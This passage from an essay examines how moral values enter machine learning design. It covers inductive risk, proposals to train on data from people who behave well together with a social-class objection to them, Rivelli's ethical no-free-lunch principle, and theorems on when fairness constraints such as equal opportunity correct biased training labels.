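The philosopher Heather Douglas gave the argument its modern form in 2000. As Brown reconstructs it, her version starts from the premise that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors. Weighing those consequences requires moral values when they include harm to people. Scientists risk such errors throughout an investigation, including when they choose a method, interpret ambiguous data, or announce a result. Moral values therefore have a legitimate role within scientific reasoning. This conclusion applies only where errors could foreseeably harm people, but that includes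 nearly any program that makes decisions about people.

### Jeffrey's reply and the answers to it

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey objected that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio and a veterinarian about to give the same vaccine to a monkey both want to know whether it is free of active virus, but they have very different things at stake. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, can't serve them both. It would be better to give them the probability and let each decide. Some scholars doubt that Jeffrey fully endorsed this division of labor, but it has become the standard reply to Rudner.

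Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others suits machine learning rather well. The screening program could report a probability of 5%, 30% or 70% and let the hospital set the threshold. GRADE similarly gave reviewers a probability that helped them decide how closely to read a file.

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders respond that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Critics say that this describes ideal reasoners, not working scientists, though Johnson allows that a computer might come closer to the ideal. The defenders seem to be right, at least about a program that calculates its probabilities from a fixed model.

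But someone has to choose the model, and this is a harder problem for Jeffrey. GRADE's developers affected the probabilities it reported by sorting schools into three categories and deciding how many imaginary applicants to add to each school's record. Brown argues that such decisions are too numerous and complex for scientists to pass them all on to whoever uses the results.

Different uses can also call for different models. Suppose three kinds of patient are equally common, and an engineer must choose between two imperfect models:

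| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Model 1 | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 30% | 45% |

Each model is off by 15 percentage points for one kind of patient, so they have the same mean squared error. A hospital that flags patients above 20% needs model 2, because model 1 would not flag the second kind, while a hospital that flags patients above 50% needs model 1, because model 2 would not flag the third. The log loss that GRADE used happens to favor model 2. An engineer who intends only to report probabilities may therefore still need to know how they will be used. This difficulty shrinks as models get closer to the true probabilities, so Jeffrey's reply is strongest where data are plentiful and the model is flexible, neither of which was true of GRADE.

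Some philosophers have continued to defend the value-free ideal. Henschen argued in 2021 that the risks of error at earlier stages add up to the total uncertainty of the final hypothesis, which scientists can report. Brown answers that this confuses uncertainty with inductive risk. Scientists can combine probabilities into one number, but the possible harms may be of different kinds, and an error at an early stage may hurt different people from an error at the end.

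Brown also points out that a scientist who hedges every statement is less likely to be wrong but also less useful to the people who need advice. How far to hedge is itself a practical and moral question.

Many programs can't leave the decision to a person. Johnson notes that most go beyond estimating probabilities and classify new cases. When a self-driving car detects a pedestrian, nobody has time to review its output before it brakes or drives on.

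### Trade-offs in design

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developing a machine learning system requires many human decisions, and that these involve trade-offs that reflect values. The paper concerns systems that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Biddle finds values at six stages: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how open to be about the system once it is in use. GRADE's makers faced similar decisions. They framed the problem as predicting the committee's approval instead of a student's later success, and they chose to give reviewers a probability instead of a verdict.

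Sterkenburg objects that Biddle uses "algorithm" both for the learning procedure and for the model it produces. The distinction matters because unequal error rates in a finished model could come from the learning procedure's inductive bias, the data, or a threshold someone set afterwards.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, deny that all such trade-offs require moral judgment. By their definition, a trade-off exists only if no option satisfies both aims and the choice is hard because each option is worse than the other in some relevant way. They examine the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability, which is roughly how well people can understand how a model works. In some cases the two do not conflict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin built a model that uses three rules about age and past crimes to predict re-arrest as accurately as a complex commercial system.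 For mammograms, researchers have built a neural network that compares parts of an image with typical examples and highlights the areas it used. Its accuracy is close to the best available.

In other cases one aim matters more. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is hard to interpret, but Grote and Buchholz think accuracy should come first because they regard its predictions as hypotheses for laboratories to test.

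They limit their claim to supervised learning (learning from labeled examples) and to settings where the purpose is well specified. Within those limits, they make a good case that designers shouldn't assume a moral dilemma before checking whether better modeling would remove it. However, specifying the purpose often involves values. Accuracy comes first for AlphaFold because its users currently want structures more than an explanation of how proteins fold. Rudin's model removes the need to choose between accuracy and interpretability, but someone still has to decide whether a court should hold a defendant's age against them.

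Finding that many models are equally accurate can even leave more room for values in choosing among them. For example, two admissions programs might each overlook 20 strong applicants, mostly from small colleges in one case and mostly from abroad in the other. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either program, so whoever chooses one is also choosing which group's strong applicants will be overlooked more often.

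These arguments support a narrower conclusion than Johnson's. Epistemic reasons can justify much of a program's inductive bias without being moral reasons themselves. But they can't determine how much worse one mistake is than another, and any program that acts on its predictions depends on an implicit answer, which we can calculate. For example, a department that fully reads every file whose probability of being strong is above t, and no others, acts as if overlooking a strong applicant were (1 − t)/t times as bad as wasting a review. The ratio is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.1. If nobody in the department discussed the ratio, a programmer chose it or it came with the software.

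## The proposal to choose biases for ethical reasons

If a program's design involves value judgments whether or not anyone discusses them, its designers could make those judgments deliberately. In the toy admissions problem, five past decisions left eight rules possible. Suppose the department decides that attending a well-known school should never count for or against an applicant, because it mostly reflects what the applicant's parents could afford. Each of the three undecided kinds of applicant must then get the same decision as a kind the committee has already ruled on. Only the rule that admits everyone with high grades does this, so one moral decision settles all three open cases without contradicting any past decision.

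Dignum and Bensch describe the general form of the proposal. Designers remove from the model class every rule that violates some ethical requirement, such as equal error rates for men and women, and the learner searches the rules that remain. This increases the inductive bias to reduce an unwanted bias in the finished model. The search usually becomes much harder, and the designers still need to know which requirement to impose.

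The fullest case for choosing biases on ethical grounds, Fabi and Hagendorff's *Why we need biased AI* (2022), is mainly about training data. Its first proposal is to build human mental shortcuts into learning algorithms, such as relying on the single most useful cue, so that they predict better from little data. These shortcuts would be inductive biases in the strict sense, but they are meant to improve accuracy. The second proposal is to train systems on data from people whose conduct is ethically desirable, which changes the training data but not the algorithm's inductive biases. Fabi and Hagendorff call their ideas tentative. The preprint's subtitle mentions "cognitive and ethical" biases, while that of the journal version (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2024) mentions only cognitive ones.

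### Learning from people who behave well

Engineers often train systems on all the behavioral data they can get, so the systems learn what people do on average, including their prejudice and carelessness. Many researchers respond by trying to remove bias from the data, but Fabi and Hagendorff think this encourages a "myth of neutrality". They argue that perfect fairness is unachievable, because several definitions of it provably conflict, and that neutrality can itself be a political stance. They would rather have designers openly favor good conduct. There is a precedent in medicine, where developers of systems that read X-rays let only experts label the images.

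The argument that no dataset is neutral supports the proposal less than it seems to. It rules out the objection that deliberately selecting data would spoil its neutrality, but a deliberate selection could still be worse than an accidental one. The case for the proposal therefore depends on its applications, of which Fabi and Hagendorff describe four.

Fabi and Hagendorff's most persuasive example is self-driving cars. Some manufacturers get training labels by recording how human drivers steer, accelerate and brake, and a car that learns from all of them will learn to tailgate sometimes. Fabi and Hagendorff want traffic psychologists to help engineers recognize safe drivers and exclude other drivers' data or give it less weight. Some of the signs of unsafe drivers they list are behaviors, such as following too closely or shouting. Others are traits that correlate with crashes, including being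 young, male, impulsive or in poor mental health, and having a lower income.

Social media platforms rank posts largely to keep users engaged, which favors posts that provoke quick reactions. The proposal is to train the ranking on slower, more reflective use, which a platform could estimate from how people scroll and how fast they comment. An earlier and longer version, *Linking Human And Machine Behavior* (Hagendorff, 2021), also proposes favoring data from users with more education and without extreme political or religious views. Hagendorff reports, from a single source, that internal committees at Facebook once urged lower scores for content from very active users on the far left and far right, and that its leadership refused. People are less likely to agree on what counts as good conduct on social media than on what counts as good driving. Someone who reads slowly isn't necessarily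 fair-minded, and some views that most people once found extreme, such as the abolition of slavery, were right.

An online shop could train its recommendations, search ranking and prices only on customers who care about their health and the environment. Everyone else would then see more of what those customers buy. The shop would be trying to change its customers' habits, whereas the car only has to drive well. Hagendorff himself describes sustainable products as more expensive, so poorer shoppers could get recommendations based on the habits of richer people.

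For chatbots, designers would favor text that had passed through editors, publishers or peer reviewers, or that came from skilled writers. Possible signs of quality include the author's education, occupation, intelligence and even typing patterns. Fabi and Hagendorff concede that ordinary people's writing can make a chatbot sound more natural, but they expect it to contain more slang, insults and strong biases. Experiments on text-quality filters can test part of that expectation. Education does not guarantee freedom from prejudice, since the St George's program copied the prejudiced gradings of a panel that selected students for a medical school.

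### The world as it is and as it should be

Fabi and Hagendorff take from Dignum, Bensch and Thomas Hellström a distinction between modeling the world as it is and modeling it as it should be. Which one designers want depends on what the model is for. A program that tells customers whether a bank will approve their loans should reproduce the bank's prejudices, because otherwise it will mislead the customers, but a program that advises the bank should not. GRADE modeled the world as it was, but the department used it for advice.

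A model of the world as it should be requires a standard from outside the data. In 2018 only 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and an image search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of men. Google reportedly changed its algorithm to show more women, but it couldn't determine from the 5% figure what percentage to show instead. Showing women in half the pictures would match their share of the population, while some other percentage might match their share of qualified candidates. People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about which to use.

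People can disagree even about whether the data contain a bias. Suppose one group has lower average test scores than another. Someone who thinks the test measures ability well will see no bias in it. Someone who believes the groups have equal ability will conclude that the test is faulty. A third person may accept that the difference in ability is real and blame it on unfair treatment earlier in life. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces many disputes over bias and fairness to prior beliefs of this kind. All three beliefs fit the same scores, so choosing among them is another case of underdetermination, and it also raises a moral question.

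Fabi and Hagendorff contrast their approach with debiasing because they add a bias instead of removing one. The difference is partly a matter of wording, since removing a bias also requires an ideal to aim at and, as Dignum and Bensch point out, can be described as introducing a good bias.

Unlike other methods, selection can only keep or discard what people actually did. Engineers can learn from careful drivers because such drivers exist. But if everyone on an admissions committee marked down women, no choice among its members would produce fair decisions. The department would have to correct the records or, as with the well-known schools, restrict the rules that the learner can output.

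### Rivelli's principle

In the proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025), Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, argues that designers can't avoid choosing an ideal by letting a machine work out ethics for itself from enough data. His "ethical no-free-lunch principle" holds that people must choose ethical biases for a machine at some stage, either before or after it learns. He supports the principle in three ways and thinks each is enough by itself.

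One problem is the gap between "is" and "ought", which David Hume described in 1739. Facts alone never imply that anyone ought to do something; at least one premise must express a value. A car that learns from recordings of aggressive city drivers will put speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, and nothing in the recordings marks this as wrong. Adding books on ethics doesn't solve the problem, because a language model learns "lying is wrong" as another fact about what people write, and because moral philosophers contradict one another. Rivelli's main example is Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments about everyday situations. It predicted such judgments accurately but tended to fail in culturally unfamiliar cases, such as conflicts between a person's autonomy and the norms of a community.

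The gap is real, but it concerns how moral views are justified, not how people acquire them. Children pick up moral habits from examples without deriving them from anything. A machine might similarly acquire fairly consistent habits from data that nobody had selected for ethical reasons, but those data wouldn't give it a reason to think the habits were right. Anyone who relied on the machine would therefore be adding a premise, such as "do what most of these people would approve of". This is a moral choice, as Rivelli says, but it can be very general, and it doesn't commit anyone to favoring data from good people.

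His appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems relies on Wolpert's equal weights, as Dotan's did, though he could use Mitchell's weaker point instead. Either way, he still has to show that the choice of bias is an ethical one. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, draws on Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply to the theorems and suggests that it may be unfair to hold the general problems of induction against moral learning in particular.

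Rivelli makes the connection to ethics with the example of a hospital that uses logistic regression to label emergency patients as high-risk or low-risk. The model gives too little weight to unusual combinations of symptoms, which are often crucial in elderly patients and those with weak immune systems. The hospital also flags only patients whose estimated probability is at least 0.80, which saves money on false alarms but misses more early cases. By the formula (1 − t)/t, a hospital with this threshold acts as if missing a high-risk patient were only a quarter as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that once they saw the number, so the threshold clearly involves an ethical choice. However, the choice is ethical because of the consequences of the errors. This is the argument from inductive risk, and the theorems add nothing to it. The threshold also isn't an inductive bias, since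 the hospital can change it without retraining the model.

The remaining support is the "ought-is gap", a term from the bioethicist Bryan Sisk and colleagues for the work of applying principles to cases. A nurse who accepts that patients deserve fair treatment must still decide whom to see first. Rivelli argues that applying a principle means hearing from the people it affects, trying it out and revising it, and that this requires human beings. He admits that this support is weaker than the other two, and that machines which keep learning from their surroundings might partly close the gap. The support also falls short of his conclusion, because patients' complaints could simply be more data for the machine. If someone must also decide how much each complaint should count, the reason is the gap between "is" and "ought", so this support isn't independent.

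The principle is probably true, but partly because it is so easy to satisfy. Rivelli counts even choosing which texts to include, or having a person demonstrate the right behavior, as confirmation. The principle therefore fits Fabi and Hagendorff's view that neutrality is impossible. It would be equally true of a system whose designers chose badly.

### Justifying the moral assumptions

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, studies how much computation moral problems require. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible because most of these problems are too hard to solve exactly. But he thinks the main problem for moral machine learning is justifying the moral assumptions the machine needs in order to learn.

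Learning theory helps show why. Suppose a machine has to learn which acts are courageous from twenty yes/no features, and that some list of required features labels every act correctly. As with the admissions lists, the small class of rules reduces the number of examples needed. According to a formula that Stenseke gives, about 340 labeled acts are enough for an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and a graduate student could label that many in an afternoon. But someone must also choose the twenty features and assume that a list can capture courage. If the student believes that refusing to fight is always cowardly, the machine will learn that just as quickly, and the formula will give the same guarantee, because it measures error against the student's labels.

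Stenseke quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote in 1962 that the builders of an induction machine must decide in advance which things it should treat as similar. Kelly's symmetry account of bias also left open which things to treat as similar. Stenseke adds that one may doubt whether moral learning systems can produce any new moral insight, since their makers must already know much of the answer.

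Hagendorff believes that moral intuitions are a good enough guide outside complicated dilemmas, because people seldom dispute the value of rationality, impulse control and concern for others. He finds the same agreement in personality psychology, where one end of a scale is usually considered better, such as being more conscientious, more open to experience or more extraverted. Such a preference seems fine for impulse control in drivers, but it is much less clear why data from a sociable, cheerful person should be morally better than data from a shy one.

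Agreement is also weaker evidence than Hagendorff suggests. Stenseke calls the hope that an established convention is a good one "optimistic conservatism". A convention can last simply because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, even when they would all be better off with another. In the 1970s the selectors at St George's may well have agreed about what made a good applicant.

### The objection from social class

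Several of the proposed signs of good conduct are also signs of social class. These include education and occupation for language, education for social media in Hagendorff's version, and income for driving. Hagendorff even lists "low education", alongside risky behavior and bad language, among the less esteemed traits that should make a person's data count for less.

Selecting training data by traits such as education can carry an existing inequality into a new system. Suppose 1,000 people from poor families and 1,000 from rich families write equal amounts of text, and that 20% of the first group and 60% of the second have degrees. If a company trains a chatbot only on what the 800 graduates wrote, the share of text by people from poor families falls from half to a quarter. These people already had less chance of getting a degree, and the selection also gives them less influence on a system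 that everyone uses. The chatbot may also understand them less well.

Fabi and Hagendorff themselves supply the key premise of this objection. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, they write that a person's position in society is largely "hereditary" and that injustice can affect it. They add that this position shapes how people use digital technology, and therefore what their data look like. They use this to explain why data differ in ethical quality, but it is also a reason to suspect that some of the differences they would select for result from injustice.

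Ordinary checks for discrimination could easily miss the problem. Dignum and Bensch observe that lists of protected attributes include race and gender, for example, but not income. A bank that turns away people with very low incomes is technically doing the same thing as one that turns away an ethnic group, but society condemns only the second. A check for race or gender would catch selection by class only to the extent that class correlated with one of them.

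The best defense of the proposal starts from the point that leaving someone out of a dataset doesn't always wrong them. A drunk driver has no grounds for complaint if a car doesn't learn from him, and he will be safer on the road with cars that learned from sober people. Laypeople don't complain that only experts label X-rays. Hagendorff says he wants to rank types of behavior and traits, not individuals, and that a bias is acceptable if a legitimate task requires it. His example is a fire service that needs people who can lift heavy weights and so hires more men than women. He also points out that developers already impose their values on millions of users without asking them. Choosing those values carefully, publishing the criteria and consulting widely would be an improvement, though who should have the final say is a separate question.

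This defense works well when the designers select for the conduct itself. It doesn't work for income, which isn't driving conduct. Suppose that half of 1,000 drivers have low incomes, and that 20% of the poorer half and 10% of the richer half drive dangerously. Excluding everyone with a low income would remove 400 safe drivers, and 10% of those who remained would still be dangerous. If the cars' own sensors identified 80% of dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones, using them instead would exclude only 34 safe drivers and reduce the dangerous share to about 3.5%. In this example the fairer method also works much better. Adding income to the sensor data might improve the selection slightly, but it would exclude some careful drivers for being poor.

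The amended proposal still works for cars, although engineers would have to monitor drivers closely. In response to privacy worries, Hagendorff says that companies already track people for marketing and could use anonymized data. The proposal is harder to amend for online shopping, because what people buy depends on what they can afford. A customer who picks the cheapest food may care as much about health as one who buys organic vegetables, but the shop's records wouldn't show it.

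A designer who wants less insulting language can remove insults, whoever wrote them, and ignore the author's education, but the filter's mistakes still matter. Hagendorff argues that misjudging individuals would skew the selection only if it happened in an overwhelming number of cases. That is true of random mistakes, which largely cancel out, but not of mistakes that all affect the same people. Suppose 5% of acceptable texts are in a dialect, and a filter wrongly rejects 80% of those and no others. The filter keeps 96% of the acceptable texts, but the dialect's share falls from 5% before filtering to about 1% after.

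## Mathematical models of when a fairness rule corrects the data

The makers of the text filter wanted to measure quality, but they partly measured dialect. Similarly, an admissions department cares about ability but sees only grades, letters and test scores. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) mathematically model this gap between what people want to measure and what they can observe. They show that methods for making an algorithm fair depend on assumptions about the gap, and that a method can cause unfairness when its assumption is false.

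### What we care about and what we measure

Their model has three spaces, each with a distance that measures how much any two members differ. In the construct space, two people are close if they are alike in the traits that ought to determine the decision. In the observed space, they are close if their measurements are alike. The decision space contains the outcomes. For example, a college may want students with grit, roughly the ability to persevere towards a goal. Grit belongs to the construct space, and an applicant's score on a grit questionnaire belongs to the observed space.

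A learner has access only to the observed space, so its designers have to assume something about the other one. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that measuring people barely changes the distances between them:

|distance in traits − distance in measurements| ≤ ε

for every pair of people and some small ε. "We're all equal" means that groups such as men and women have nearly the same distribution of the relevant traits.

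Suppose that half of each of two groups is qualified, but a faulty test passes 50% of one group and 30% of the other. A program that follows the test will be unfair to the second group, while one that admits both groups at the same rate can avoid this. If the test is instead accurate, and 50% of one group and 30% of the other really are qualified, a program that follows it is fair. Admitting 40% of each group would then be unfair, because it would turn away qualified people in the first group and admit unqualified ones in the second.

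Friedler and colleagues call a program fair if people with similar traits get similar decisions. They prove that, even with accurate measurements, a program with only yes/no outputs can't fully achieve this unless it gives everyone the same answer, because any cut-off separates some people who are almost identical.

They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". The groups may really differ in achievement, perhaps because of their schools, but the department may decide it shouldn't hold this against anyone. That was the reasoning behind ignoring well-known schools. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the justification for the first is a factual claim that evidence could refute, while the justification for the second is a moral commitment. A program that follows the second may predict achievement less accurately without this being an error.

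### A constraint that can add or remove errors

On the factual reading, a fairness rule can make a program more accurate. A fairness criterion is a statistical condition that a system must meet across groups. One such criterion, equal opportunity, requires that people who merit a positive decision get one at the same rate in every group. This is the true positive rate.

A hypothetical program learns from records of which past applicants succeeded, and it can distinguish group A from group B. One score band contains 1,000 people from group A, 60% of whom are recorded successes, and 200 from group B, 30% of whom are. Everyone outside the band is a recorded failure, so the program should reject them and only has to decide what to do with the people in the band.

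| Rule for the band | Errors according to the records | True errors if the records list half of B's successes as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A, reject B | 400 + 60 = 460 | 400 + 120 = 520 |
| Accept both | 400 + 140 = 540 | 400 + 80 = 480 |
| Reject both | 600 + 60 = 660 | 600 + 120 = 720 |

A learner that minimizes recorded errors will accept group A and reject group B. This violates equal opportunity, because it accepts all of A's recorded successes and none of B's. Of the rules that satisfy equal opportunity, accepting both groups produces the fewest recorded errors.

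If the records are right, the constraint raises the number of errors from 460 to 540. If they list half of B's successes as failures, B really has 120 successes, a rate of 60% like A's, and the constraint lowers the number of errors from 520 to 480. The data are the same in both cases. Collecting more records from the same source wouldn't help, because they would show the same 30%. In the toy admissions problem, the committee could settle an open case by deciding it, but here the decisions themselves are in doubt. Whether to impose equal opportunity for the sake of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption from outside the data.

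The assumption has to be fairly strong, because accepting B reduces errors only if more than half of B's members in the band are real successes, which requires the records to have missed more than 40% of those successes. If the records missed a quarter, B would have 80 successes, and the constraint would produce 520 errors instead of 480, making the program less accurate even though the records were biased against B. The department might still want the constraint for reasons of fairness, but it would have to say that fairness was the reason.

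### The theorem of Blum and Stangl

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can correct the data in a class of such cases. In their model, a fraction r of the population belongs to a disadvantaged group B and the rest to group A. The model makes strong assumptions about the most accurate possible rule for each group. The two rules accept the same fraction of their groups and are wrong about the same fraction η of people, which is less than half, with the errors spread evenly. The two groups therefore have the same base rate, or true share of successes.

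The records for A are accurate. In B, each success stays in the data with probability β₊ and each failure with probability β₋. Each remaining success then has a probability ν of appearing as a failure. The learner has unlimited data and chooses the rule with the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the records. Blum and Stangl prove that it will choose the most accurate rule for the real population if

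(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first inequality ensures that, on the corrupted records, rejecting everyone looks worse than the best rule, and the second ensures the same for accepting everyone. Both hold whenever B is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, no matter how many of B's records are missing or wrong, as long as some remain intact.

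The proof depends on the corruption striking B's successes at random. The successes still recorded are then a random sample of all B's successes, so the best rule accepts the same share of them as it would with perfect records and still satisfies equal opportunity. Rejecting all of B might fit the corrupted records better, but the learner would then have to reject all of A too, which would add many errors because A is a large group with accurate records. In effect, the constraint makes the learner use A's records to decide about B.

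The errors in the worked example are uneven because they all fall in one score band. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the theorem to uneven errors, with η as the highest error rate for any kind of person. If the band contains the same share of each group, r is 1/6, η is 0.4 and ν is 1/2. Nobody is missing, so β₊ and β₋ are both 1. The two expressions come to 0.10 and about 0.27, so the theorem applies.

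The constraint can backfire if group B is too large. Suppose B had 600 people in the band instead of 200, with the same recorded success rate and the same mislabeling. Accepting both groups would produce 820 recorded errors and rejecting both would produce 780, so a learner bound by equal opportunity would reject everyone and make 960 true errors. Without the constraint, it would accept A alone and make 760 true errors.

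Equal opportunity is therefore sometimes a good inductive bias even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Like the design of the digit reader, it removes rules from the model class because of a belief about the world, in this case about how often the records are wrong and for whom.

### Why similar criteria fail

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, the share of failures that the program accepts, to be equal across groups. It can't correct mislabeled records, although it sounds like a stricter version of equal opportunity. Suppose the score band contains half of each group. If the program accepts everyone in the band, its actual false positive rate is about 29% in both groups. The rate calculated from the records is 41% in B, however, because 60 real successes are recorded as failures. A learner that must satisfy equalized odds on the records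 therefore can't choose the best rule, even though that rule satisfies the criterion in reality.

Demographic parity requires the program to accept the same fraction of each group. Blum and Stangl show that this criterion can fail when records are missing. Suppose half of each group succeeds and a perfect rule is available. If half of B's successes never enter the data, the perfect rule accepts half of A but only a third of the B members who remain, so demographic parity rules it out.

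A simpler remedy is to give B's recorded successes extra weight until B's success rate matches A's. This works if successes are missing or mislabeled, but it can fail if failures are missing too. Suppose that B has 800 people and 200 of them are successes, the same 25% as in A. Two-thirds of the 600 failures never enter the data, and half of the successes are recorded as failures. The data then show 100 successes among 400 people, which is still 25%. Because the two groups' rates already match, reweighting changes nothing and an auditor comparing the rates would find no difference, even though half of the people in B whom the program should accept are recorded as failures. In this example, equal opportunity still recovers the best rule.

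These results show that it is risky to choose a criterion because it sounds fair. A designer has to know what kind of errors the records contain, and real records may contain errors that no simple model covers. For example, a prejudiced committee might mostly misjudge applicants from group B who attended unfamiliar schools. B's recorded successes would then not be a representative sample of its real ones, and the first step of the proof would fail. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such models can't accurately represent historical and social biases.

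They relax one of the conditions by letting the program decline to decide uncertain cases. A similar guarantee then holds for the cases it does decide, whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the best such program satisfies equal opportunity on those cases and the two inequalities still hold. GRADE similarly left middling files to human reviewers.

### When the criteria conflict

Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates. When base rates differ, some popular criteria contradict each other. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider programs that give each person a probability of success. They require calibration, which means that in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% probability succeed, and likewise for every other probability. They also require that people who succeed get the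 same average probability in both groups, and that people who fail do too.

The proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average probability given to its failures and y the average given to its successes. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to its base rate, so

(1 − b)x + by = b, or x = (b/(1 − b)) × (1 − y)

If the base rates are 50% and 30%, this gives x = 1 − y for one group and x = (3/7)(1 − y) for the other. The same x and y must satisfy both equations, which is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning that the program predicts perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so imperfect predictions can satisfy them too.

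Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes/no predictions. She was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and it is related to the other rates by

false positive rate = (b/(1 − b)) × ((1 − precision)/precision) × true positive rate

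If two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, a program can have 70% precision and a 70% true positive rate in both groups but different false positive rates. In the first group, it finds 350 of the 500 positives and makes 500 positive predictions, so 150 of the 500 negatives are false positives, a rate of 30%. In the second, it finds 210 of the 300 positives and makes 300 positive predictions, so 90 of the 700 negatives are false positives, a rate of about 13%. If a positive prediction means a longer sentence, an innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get one by mistake. The program could equalize the false positive rates only by giving up equal precision or equal true positive rates.

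This is arithmetic, so it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, but the result depends on the base rates one puts in. When the program in the worked example accepts both groups, its recorded precision is 60% for A and 30% for B, which an auditor might call unfair to A. If the records list half of B's successes as failures, the true precision is 60% for both groups. The conflict then exists only in the records, and the program satisfies every criterion in this section at once.

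*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, a paper from January 2025, builds on this possibility.

This paper adopts the "we're all equal" assumption and estimates what each applicant's features would have been if traits such as race or sex had no effect on them. The program then treats applicants alike if their adjusted features are alike. Designers need a diagram of which traits cause which to make this adjustment, and they have to assume much of it.

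Where base rates really differ, the conflict between fairness criteria shrinks as predictions improve. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a program whose true and false positive rates are 70% and 30% in both groups has a precision of 70% in the first group and 50% in the second. If those rates improve to 95% and 5%, precision rises to 95% and 89%, a gap many people could accept. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 study of real data, which similarly found that several criteria can be satisfied together if small violations are allowed, and that better models make this easier. The paper also notes that results about yes/no outcomes do not necessarily apply to numerical ones, such as a student's final grade.

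*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) makes the conflict look worse by extending the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that altering features to hide group membership can make them useless for prediction. Suppose that 50% of one group and 30% of the other succeed, and that strong letters go to 80% of successes and 20% of failures in both groups. Strong letters then go to 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, so they carry some information about which group an applicant belongs to. To remove that information without treating the successes or failures of the two groups differently, designers would have to make strong letters equally common among successes and failures, and the letters would no longer help predict who succeeds.

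In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question whether base rates are fixed, since people may change their behavior in response to a program. For example, an agency might inspect firms in two industries, one of which finds it more expensive to obey the rules. The agency could first randomize some of its decisions to make the error rates equal, then adjust the fines until firms in both industries comply equally often. Precision and error rates would then match, but two firms with the same inspection result might pay different fines. Penn and Patty show that this difference can be avoided in many circumstances, but not all. Their solution only works if people can still change their behavior in response to the stakes, so it can't correct records of what applicants did years ago.

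Surveys can show which criterion the public prefers, but they can't show whether a set of records is accurate. That takes other evidence.

### Evidence from outside the records

The most direct way to test whether the records are right is to recheck some of the labels. No amount of the original data could settle this question, but a recheck might take an afternoon. In the worked example, the records list 140 people in B's part of the band as failures. If the records missed half of B's successes, 60 of those 140 really succeeded, and a reliable check of ten people chosen at random from the 140 would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the records are right, the check would find none.

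A reliable check is hard to find. A second committee with the same prejudices would confirm the first one's mistakes. A department could instead track how its students perform, but it can't learn how rejected applicants would have performed unless it admits some of them as an experiment.

Some researchers look for mislabeling within the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for the training examples that contributed most to a model's mistakes on test cases, since those examples may have wrong labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) audits images in which people have marked the outline of an object. The picture provides evidence of where the outline should be, and the audit can detect errors as long as the pattern of mislabeling can be distinguished from that evidence. Even so, the paper treats its measures as indicators of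 possible bias and recommends confirming them with a small set of clean labels. Such methods would not detect the mislabeling in the worked example, because the program has no information that distinguishes the people in B's part of the band from one another, and the test cases come from the same records.

Checking labels is probably more useful than counting each group's members in the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabeled some of a disadvantaged group's successes as failures and found that this affected fairness considerably more than leaving out members of the group did. Even weak mislabeling had a sizable effect.

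Experiments on the people who produce the labels can also provide evidence of bias. Blum and Stangl cite a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more replies. Because the names were random, differences in ability can't explain the result, so employers' replies are biased labels of merit. The theorem also requires that real applicants from both groups be equally qualified, which the experiment doesn't show.

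Friedler and colleagues cite question-by-question research on the SAT, an American college admissions test, which found that verbal questions functioned differently for African-American students. Studies of this kind usually compare students with similar total scores, so they can miss a bias that affects every question equally.

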